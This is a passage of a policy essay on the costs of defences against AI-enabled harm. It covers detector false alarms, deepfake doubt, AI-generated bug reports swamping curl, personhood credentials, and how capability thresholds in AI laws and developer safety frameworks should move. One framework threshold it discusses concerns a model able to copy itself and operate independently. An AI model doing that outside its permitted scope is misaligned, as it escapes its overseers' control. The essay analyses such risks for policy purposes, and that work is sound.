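| Legitimate | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9% of the flagged messages are fraudulent. Blocking them all is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping a fraudulent message is at least ten times the harm of blocking a legitimate one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the fraudulent share of flagged messages to about half.

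The problem gets worse when other defenses succeed. If criminals cut back to 100 fraudulent messages, the detector catches 99 and still flags 9,999 legitimate ones, so 99% of its alarms are false. The burden of false alarms stays the same even though the harm has fallen by 90%.

Filtering by sender reputation puts small mail servers at a disadvantage because they have little sending history. In 2022 the programmer Carlos Fenollosa announced that he had stopped running his own mail server after 23 years because big providers kept rejecting or hiding his messages. A provider loses almost nothing when it blocks one small server, but the server's owner can lose contact with most of the people he writes to.

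Banks can do more damage by closing an account. In February 2024, Parliament's Treasury Committee published figures showing that eight British banks had closed over 140,000 business accounts in a year. Many of the closures had nothing to do with fraud, but some followed suspicions of financial crime. A bank that suspects money laundering may be legally barred from telling the customer why it is acting, so an innocent customer can't easily correct the mistake.

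Even a low error rate can also produce many false accusations of using AI when a detector checks many papers. In 2023 Vanderbilt University turned off a detector of AI-written text made by the company Turnitin, which claimed a false-alarm rate of 1%. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 student papers to Turnitin the year before, so even that rate could have meant about 750 wrongful accusations. Detectors also make more errors on writing by non-native English speakers. Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam, and the detectors flagged an average of 61% as AI-written. An accused student usually can't prove that she wrote the paper herself.

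### Doubting what is real

Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny genuine evidence. Bernardi and colleagues use the term *liar's dividend* for what a public figure gains by dismissing a real recording as fake.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians can regain support by calling a real scandal false. Participants read about a real scandal or saw it on video, and some then read the politician's denial. The denial won back some support among people who had read about the scandal, but had little effect on those who had seen it on video. The experiments ran from 2020 to 2022, before ordinary people could generate realistic video cheaply, and viewers may trust video less now.

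Warnings about fakes can add to the doubt. In two experiments by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to think real videos were fake, and didn't help them identify manipulated ones. Hoes and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, where fact-checks and tips on spotting misinformation made people less likely to believe false statements, but also true ones.

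This side effect can outweigh the benefit if most of what people see is true. Suppose that 95 of every 100 stories are true, and that a warning cuts belief in false stories from 40% to 30% and in true ones from 80% to 75%. Before the warning, people believe two false stories and reject 19 true ones, so they misjudge 21 in 100. Afterwards they misjudge about 25. A correction attached to one fake avoids most of this side effect because it gives people no reason to doubt other stories.

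### How AI-written reports overwhelmed curl

Many organisations rely on strangers to tell them about problems, and AI has made it very easy to send them a plausible report. The open-source program curl, which transfers data over networks, is a well-documented case. Daniel Stenberg, who started it almost 30 years ago, estimates that about 30 billion copies exist in phones, cars, televisions and other products.

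In 2019 curl began a *bug bounty*, a program that paid people who reported real security flaws. It had confirmed 87 flaws and paid over $100,000 by the time it closed in January 2026, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026). The share of reports that were correct had once been above 15%, but it fell below 5% in 2025. Some reporters had let AI invent flaws, and others exaggerated what they found. In one week of December 2025, the team received nine reports and confirmed one, according to *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2025). AI also made the reports longer, and one ran to 736 lines.

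The bounty made bad reports worth sending. curl had paid an average of about $1,150 per confirmed flaw, so someone whose reports were right one time in 100 could expect about $11 per report, probably more than it cost to generate the report with an AI model. The curl team had to check the other 99. Charging a fee for each report would have shifted some of this burden to the sender. Stenberg rejected this because collecting small international payments is a lot of work, and because a fee would put off some people who had found real flaws. At the time, other projects that paid for reports hadn't seen a similar surge, so curl's experience may have been unusually bad.

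The junk reports stopped when the payments ended, but the workload kept growing. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported in April that submissions were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% were correct. With twice as many reports, each at least three times as likely to be correct, the project had at least six times as many flaws to repair. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and Python, told Stenberg in an informal poll they saw the same trend.

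By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day. Stenberg usually worked about 50 hours a week on the project, but in *The pressure* he wrote that he was working more than ever and that his wife was concerned about his hours. He wanted more of the companies that use curl to buy support contracts so that the project could pay more developers.

In July the team stopped accepting reports for a month. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the maintainers recovered and could work on other things. Paying customers kept their support during the break, but no new company signed up. Stenberg concludes that commercial users weren't worried, but they may also have expected the maintainers to come back and do the work. At the spring's rate, about 30 reports would have arrived that month, four or five of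 them describing real flaws. Any real flaws that people waited until August to report stayed unfixed for longer.

The flaws kept coming after the break. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) said the team had brought forward its next release to 14 October because one of the 22 flaws it would fix was serious.

AI companies have since taken on part of the cost. Anthropic runs a service that scans important open-source software, and curl joined it in the autumn. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl's team confirmed five of the 45 findings as security flaws and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and for the last one, the suggested repair would have created the reported flaw. About nine in ten findings were therefore wrong about security, but most of those were still useful because they identified ordinary bugs. Anthropic pays for the search,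 but curl's maintainers still have to check the findings and write the repairs.

### Would proof of personhood cost less?

curl would have an easier job if a banned reporter couldn't return under another name. A *personhood credential* would make this possible by letting someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set two requirements for such a system. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody may be able to link what that person does on different websites.

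A person visits an issuer, such as a government office, or shows it a document. The issuer gives the person a credential to keep on their phone. When the person joins a website, the phone creates a pseudonym for that site and a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that the pseudonym belongs to someone with a valid credential without revealing who. The person always has the same pseudonym on that website and a different one everywhere else. The issuer and the websites can't connect the pseudonyms even if they pool their records. An AI system can't get a credential by itself because it can't appear in person or break the cryptography.

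A website could then limit each person to one account, or keep out someone it had banned, without setting puzzles or asking for a passport. The credential doesn't show who wrote a message, so a real person could still send curl a report that AI had made up, but only until the project banned him. People might also rent out their credentials, so fake accounts would still be possible but much more expensive. If the rent were $5, 10,000 accounts would cost a spammer $50,000.

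Such a ban would also make false positives more damaging. Today, someone a website wrongly bans can usually open another account. With one credential per person, the ban could be permanent, so each website would need a fair way to appeal.

The main privacy objection is that the mathematics protects only the credential, so a website can still identify people by asking for a phone number or tracking their browser. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in privacy is essential to free expression, and that issuers and websites could gain too much power. They argue that without the credential, websites overrun by AI may demand full proof of identity, and they mention a Chinese proposal to tie online activity to people's legal identities. But their argument holds only if websites accept the credential instead of an identity document, and a website could ask for both.

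Credentials could also exclude people. The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and others have no smartphone. Adler and colleagues suggest having several issuers, some of which could rely on personal connections or biometrics instead of government documents. But one person could then get a credential from each issuer unless the issuers compared records, which would put privacy at risk. Governments have also intervened against a biometric project called Worldcoin, which scanned people's eyes in exchange for cryptocurrency. Kenya suspended the project in 2023, and Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data in 2024.

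The credentials look most useful for services like online forums and free trials, where one account per person matters and a mistake does limited harm. Requiring them for banking or public services would be a bad idea unless people without one had another way to get access.

### Who pays for each defense?

| Cost | Who mostly bears it | Who decides how large it is |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs and login steps | Users, especially those with disabilities | Website owners |
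| Held payments and closed accounts | Customers under suspicion | Banks |
| Blocked mail | Senders, especially small ones | Large mail providers |
| Wrongful accusations of using AI | Students and other writers | Schools, employers and detector makers |
| Doubt about real evidence | The public and people with true stories to tell | Anyone who makes fakes, false denials or broad warnings |
| Checking and repairing software flaws | Maintainers | People who send reports and companies that could fund repairs |
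| Exclusion by personhood credentials | People without documents or smartphones | Issuers and websites |

Organisations also spend their own money on defenses, and usually recover some of it through higher prices. But for most of the costs in the table, whoever decides how cautious to be loses little by being too cautious.

A bank's decision to hold a payment shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that the payment is fraudulent, L the loss if the bank lets a fraud through, and c the cost of holding a genuine payment. Holding it is worthwhile if

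q × L > (1 − q) × c

If a fraudulent payment loses £1,000 and holding a legitimate one costs £50, the bank should hold payments with more than about a 4.8% chance of being fraudulent. But if the bank must refund the £1,000 and bears only £1 of the £50, with the customer bearing the rest, it will hold any payment with more than about a 0.1% chance of fraud. Refund rules by themselves therefore give banks a reason to prevent fraud, but also to hold too many innocent customers' payments.

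A regulator could correct this by making banks compensate customers for unjustified delays, or at least publish how many genuine payments they delay. Britain has taken a smaller step on account closures. Since April 2026, banks have generally had to give 90 days' notice and a reason before closing a new account. The rules make exceptions where a bank suspects serious crime, so they give the least protection to customers whom a bank wrongly suspects.

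## Should risk thresholds stay fixed or move as society adapts?

AI developers are tempted to make their safeguards too weak, because they pay for the safeguards while other people suffer most of the harm if those safeguards are inadequate. Many of the rules meant to restrain developers rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. It may be reasonable to relax a threshold if society has adapted to the capability, but companies and regulators also change thresholds for reasons unrelated to adaptation.

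### Three reasons to move a threshold

One reason is that defenses have improved. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards on any model that can clone a voice well enough to get into a bank account by phone. Once every bank asks for a registered device instead, no clone can do that, and the regulator can drop the requirement. (It might still want a rule about calls to relatives.)

Another argument for moving a threshold is that similar models are already available. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a company with an equally capable closed model could argue that its own safeguards prevented little harm, because criminals could download GLM-5.3 instead. That may be right, but the release didn't fix any flaws in Firefox or PHP. The company's model adds less risk only because GLM-5.3 has already raised the risk.

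The last reason applies to rules that use computing power as a stand-in for ability. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same ability, so a regulator has to lower the threshold to keep covering models with that ability.

Of the three reasons, only better defenses show that society has become safer. The other two may justify changing a rule, but a company that relies on them shouldn't claim that the capability has become less dangerous.

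### Computing power as a threshold

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

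A fixed computation threshold is easy to apply, since a developer knows before training starts roughly how much computation it will use. But as hardware gets cheaper, more developers can afford to exceed the threshold. Suppose that 10²⁵ operations cost $15 million today. If the number of operations per dollar keeps doubling every two years, they will cost under $2 million in six years, and a company far behind the frontier could have the same duties as the leaders.

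Better algorithms, meanwhile, reduce the computation an ability requires, so a model with that ability can fall below a fixed threshold. If the computation needed halves every nine months, the rate that Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition, an ability that took 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations would take only 10²⁴ three years later. A regulator worried about a particular dangerous ability would therefore lower the threshold, while one worried about burdening small companies would raise it.

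The European Commission can amend the EU AI Act's compute threshold without a new law, although the European Parliament and member governments can object. The Act says the threshold should be changed to keep up with the state of the art, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. If the Commission raised it as the frontier advanced, the rule would stop covering older capabilities, whether or not society had adapted to them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A state agency must recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

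American export controls on computers had a similar problem. In 1999, Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop computer was fast enough to fall under limits written for much more specialised machines. Fast computers had become common, and the government raised the limits soon afterwards, even though such computers were no less useful to a foreign weapons program.

### Defining the frontier by the best existing models

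A rule can instead compare each model with other models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded in 2023, first defined frontier models as large models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Under its later definition, a general-purpose model is at the frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either standard benchmarks or tests of dangerous abilities.

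Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, came close to GPT-5 in general ability. It would probably have met the definition on its release in January 2026, because GPT-5 had been out for only five months. An identical model released that September probably would not have, because GPT-5 would have been out for over a year.

This definition keeps attention on the few developers most likely to produce something new, and spares small companies that are catching up. But a dangerous ability can fall outside the definition after a year even if nobody has done anything to reduce the danger. The definition therefore works better for a duty to look for unfamiliar risks than for a rule about a known risk, such as helping a novice make a pathogen.

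The EU's AI Act combines a fixed threshold with a moving one. The Act treats the fixed figure of 10²⁵ operations only as a sign that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe dangerous abilities in words. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the frameworks' thresholds for cyberattacks. Some of these thresholds can move without anyone rewriting them. For example, a model can reach the "High" level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. If ordinary companies improve their security, the same model may no longer meet that part of the definition.

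One of the cyber thresholds in Meta's February 2025 framework also becomes harder to reach as defenses improve, because it concerns the automated takeover of a fully patched company network that uses multi-factor authentication. The developer G42 includes attacks on unsecured targets, so its threshold doesn't become harder to reach as the best-protected companies improve. A threshold based on well-defended targets automatically accounts for adaptation, but it can miss a model that is dangerous mainly to poorly defended ones. The criminal who broke into more than 600 firewalls by trying common passwords didn't need a model that could beat a hardened network.

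OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. In August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the framework's highest level for cyberattacks. A company that acts as soon as it can't rule out a danger has less room to argue about which systems count as hardened.

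The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none specifically for cyberattacks. One concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would have to recruit if, for instance, only the AI models of 2023 existed. Because that date is fixed, the threshold doesn't loosen when other companies release stronger models.

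Anthropic has also revised its thresholds several times because it changed its mind about a threat or how to define it. In 2024 it decided that a model able to copy itself and operate independently, at the level it had first set, didn't need stronger protections, and it replaced that threshold with a checkpoint that prompts more testing. In July 2026 it specified that a model hasn't crossed the threshold for automated AI research if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI. Such changes can make a framework more accurate, but they aren't evidence of better defenses either.

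Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, measures the harm a model adds relative to a world without generative AI. After a model crosses a misuse threshold, the company also considers other public models' capabilities and safeguards when deciding whether its own safeguards are sufficient. Its response can therefore become weaker even though the threshold stays fixed.

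Google DeepMind relies on adaptation more openly. It argues that very strict protection against the theft of a model with dangerous cyber skills probably isn't warranted, because defenders could automate their work and society could adapt if the model were stolen. For biological and similar weapons, it warns that some defenses are hard to build. This distinction fits the evidence on browsers and vaccines, although the company recommends the same security level in both cases. Its argument about cyberattacks still relies on possible rather than measured adaptation.

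| Rule | What stays fixed | What can move |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The figure, if the Commission amends it |
| Frontier Model Forum | The 12-month period | The models in the comparison |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The description of each level | How hard "hardened" targets are to attack; safeguards, if a rival's are weaker |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The comparison with 2023, for new weapons | The company's definitions and its response to rivals |
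| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | The comparison with a world without generative AI | Safeguards, which depend partly on other public models |
| Meta, February 2025 | The list of harmful outcomes | How good the best defenses are; whether other models enable the same outcome |

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two kinds of baseline. A *pre-AI baseline* is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use. They also warn that with a post-AI baseline, every release can look safe while the total risk from AI becomes unacceptable.

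Suppose a certain kind of disaster has a 1% chance each year without AI, and society would accept at most 2%. Developers may release a model if it raises that chance by no more than 0.25 percentage points compared with the models already available.

| Release | Yearly chance of disaster | Points added since the last release | Points added since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.00% | | |
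| First | 1.25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | 1.50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Third | 1.75% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Fourth | 2.00% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Fifth | 2.25% | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The fifth release passes the same test as the first but takes the total over the limit. A rule that capped the total at one percentage point above the pre-AI baseline would have stopped it.

Adaptation could keep the total risk down. If defenders removed 0.25 percentage points of risk between releases, the total would never rise above 1.25%. With three releases a year, they would have to remove 0.75 points every year.

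A pre-AI baseline can account for this work if it excludes only AI and includes the defenses people have built since. Suppose an attack succeeded 2% of the time without AI in 2023, and a certain model would have raised this to 10%. After defenses improve, the rates are 0.5% without AI and 1% with the model. The model used to add eight percentage points and now adds half a point, even though the baseline still assumes no AI. A developer can therefore account for adaptation without comparing its model with its competitors'.

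Alaga and Chen want developers to state which baseline they use, be more open about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic has adopted some of these practices. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it relies heavily on the comparison with other companies to justify going ahead, its board and an oversight trust must approve the decision.

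### Comparing a model with its competitors

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. These six were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Meta's framework went further than the others by placing a model at the "critical" threshold only if a given disaster would not occur without "this particular model". Under a literal reading, two companies that released equally dangerous models on the same day could each say that its own model made no difference.

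OpenAI attached more conditions. It may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model that reaches one of OpenAI's dangerous capability levels without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer, but this requires very little if that developer has almost no safeguards.

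Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these comparisons well. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still unsure whether even its own model needed them, and a company knows much less about a competitor's model. Competitors may exaggerate their models' abilities or keep some of their safeguards secret. A company that wants to cut costs also has a reason to interpret the uncertainty in its own favor.

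Even a correct comparison doesn't show that weaker safeguards would be harmless. Suppose 1,000 people want help with a crime. Of these, 900 try a well-known company's model, whose safeguards stop 95% of them, and the other 100 use an open-weight model that refuses nothing. If everyone the company stops switches to the open-weight model, all 1,000 get help whatever the company does. If nobody switches, 145 get help, and that number rises to 775 if the company weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 25%.

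The argument depends on how many people know about the unprotected model and can use it. Williams and colleagues question whether malicious users always could, since running an open-weight model takes some skill. They also point out that two models with different strengths may help a criminal more than either would alone. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people who use a poorly protected model, so a competitor's carelessness doesn't reduce them.

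European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. The AI companies' provisions instead let a company justify weaker safeguards by comparison with other developers. If several companies use them, the least careful developer can set the standard for the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added or broadened such provisions after their first frameworks. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a statement that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on other organisations, but it kept other comparisons.

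Anthropic defends a version of this approach by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped to add safeguards while others continued, the developers with the least protected models would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't add adequate protections before reaching the next danger level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that can automate AI research, it still promises to delay if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong case that they are safe.

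This is a reasonable answer to the question of what one company can achieve, but it doesn't show that the remaining danger is acceptable. Anthropic says the situation it fears hasn't arisen yet.

### The case for moving thresholds

Even without comparing competitors, there are good reasons not to keep a threshold fixed forever. One, raised by Bernardi and colleagues, is that as prices fall, a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller developers, and perhaps one day private citizens, such as a student with a gaming computer.

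A fixed threshold can also outlast the danger. For example, a rule might require identity checks for any model that can find a certain class of software flaw. If programmers then rewrite the affected software so that such flaws can't occur, a school that uses the model to teach programming would still have to check every pupil. The checks would burden users without preventing attacks, and might keep useful tools from the small organisations that most need help defending themselves.

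A regulator can sometimes lighten a small developer's duties instead of raising the threshold, for instance by letting a university reuse tests that somebody else has run on the same model. Anthropic similarly suggests that one safety analysis could cover a category of models. Lighter duties wouldn't work for a student who runs a dangerous open-weight model at home, so a rule for such models has to apply mainly to whoever publishes them.

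### The case for keeping them

Defenses are much harder to inspect than models, and developers have an incentive to conclude that they are in place, because they can then release sooner and spend less on safeguards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, supports adding earlier warning levels but criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

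Developers can abuse the power to change a threshold after seeing a model's results. A threshold doesn't restrain a developer who relaxes it once a model has exceeded it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that organisations in other industries usually decide how much risk is acceptable before they analyse the risk. One remedy is to apply changes only to models whose testing hasn't started.

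The law gives companies some reason to be careful. Williams and colleagues think a developer could have trouble calling a harm unforeseeable if it had recognised the risk, added safeguards, and later weakened them because of a competitor. They compare this to a worker who develops cancer after exposure at five asbestos mines, though any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet some courts would hold all five liable. It isn't clear that courts would treat AI developers the same way.

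Some threshold mistakes are harder to reverse than others. If a threshold for a closed model stays too strict for a year, customers lose some useful services, and the developer can then relax it. But nobody can recall an open-weight model that was released too early. This is a reason to change thresholds slowly for open-weight releases, especially for biological capabilities, even where the best estimate is that defenses have improved.

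### A framework that counts resilience

Tse and colleagues' 2026 framework for open-weight models makes society's adaptation part of the threshold. A release crosses the threshold when the model's abilities, its likely misusers and the places people will deploy it together create more risk than society can absorb.

In the earlier formula for expected harm, N × p × L, the number of possible misusers mostly affects the number of attempts (N), and the model's abilities affect the chance that each succeeds (p). Resilience can reduce both that chance and the loss from each success (L). Together, these factors describe danger better than a model's abilities alone. Tse and colleagues conclude from this that developers should set a lower threshold for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because nobody controls an open-weight model after release.

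The framework is much less useful as a measuring tool. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgment rather than a test for each factor, and they don't say how much resilience would offset a given capability. They suggest considering public education about misinformation, the state of cybersecurity and compulsory checks on DNA orders. Two developers could agree on these facts and still reach opposite decisions. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, also has a commercial interest in releasing its own models.

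The release of GLM-5.3 shows the difficulty. Tse and colleagues present it as a good example because security partners tested the model first, other users got access next, and Z.ai published the parameters only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. Z.ai's steps gave some defenders a head start, but they don't show what defenders had achieved. A resilience test would have measured how many of the flaws the model could exploit were still open in August. PHP and GitLab both had critical flaws of this kind that nobody fixed until October.

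The framework also allows lighter checks for models well below the most capable closed models. Because this compares a model with AI that already exists, it can relax the rules for an ability to which society hasn't adapted. Tse and colleagues recognise the danger that small increases in risk will compound, and tell developers to review periodically whether the threshold for release should change, but developers would need a fixed baseline to notice the increase.

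The resilience factor is worth keeping if developers must support it with evidence from outside the company. Without that evidence, it mostly gives them another reason to release a model.

### What would justify relaxing a threshold?

The most direct evidence would come from testing an old model against current targets, as proposed earlier. A government institute could give the model today's best tools and run it against a random sample of systems in use, including badly maintained ones and those of small organisations.

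The sample has to be large. If the model fails against all of 300 randomly chosen systems, the testers can be 95% confident that it would succeed against fewer than about 1% of such systems. That would be reassuring if each attack were expensive, but criminals who could afford a million attempts would still break in 10,000 times at a 1% success rate. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, the testers would have to try the model on about 300,000 systems and see it fail every time.

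Knowing why attacks fail helps a regulator decide whether to relax a threshold. If programmers have removed the flaw, or banks no longer accept a voice as proof of identity, testers can check that change directly instead of inferring safety from a series of failed attacks. A detector that catches most attacks is a weaker reason to relax the threshold, because a better attack may soon get past it. The regulator should also check how much the number of attempts has grown.

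Such tests aren't possible for rare disasters. A regulator considering a threshold for biological weapons could check how many simulated orders DNA suppliers stop, how soon monitoring detects a simulated outbreak, and how many respirators a country has stockpiled. Good results would justify relaxing some safeguards only if the defenses also worked together in exercises. Even then, they probably wouldn't justify relaxing restrictions on publishing a model's parameters. The lack of an attack so far would add very little evidence.

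Jackson and colleagues propose combining evidence of this kind in a *Bayesian network*, in which analysts draw the steps that lead to harm and estimate the probability of each step, given the ones before it. Suppose that 20% of AI-written phishing messages pass the filter, 10% of recipients then follow the link, and 5% of those lose money. Then one message in 1,000 causes a loss. If a better filter lets through only 2%, the figure falls to one in 10,000, and the network shows which estimate has changed. The result depends on the quality of the estimates, and they offer the method as a way to make uncertainty explicit, not as a finished threshold.

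Before a developer relaxes a threshold, someone else should check the evidence that the defenses work. The developer should publish the old and new thresholds together, with the reason for the change. The relaxation could expire after a year unless the developer shows that the defenses still work. For an open-weight model, an expiry date protects people only from later releases, so the evidence has to be stronger before the threshold is relaxed.

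### When should a threshold be tightened?

A regulator should tighten a threshold when the assumptions behind it stop holding. If better tools or fine-tuning make released models more capable, the regulator should lower the level at which safeguards begin. Google DeepMind partly accounts for this by testing models with the kinds of tools people are likely to add, and by testing more often if progress is faster than expected.

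Defenses can also weaken. A government may stop paying for disease surveillance, or a manufacturer may stop updating a popular router. If a defense worked by making attacks unprofitable, a fall in the price of the AI capability can alone weaken it. The spread of AI agents can also weaken defenses by giving attackers new targets.

Regulators may also need to tighten the rules because of the total risk, even if no single model justifies it. In the earlier example, they would have to act when the yearly chance of disaster approached 2%, although every developer had followed the rule. They could lower the increase in risk allowed for each new release, or require stronger safeguards on models already on sale. They couldn't require safeguards on models whose parameters were already public, so they would have to act before the total reached the limit.
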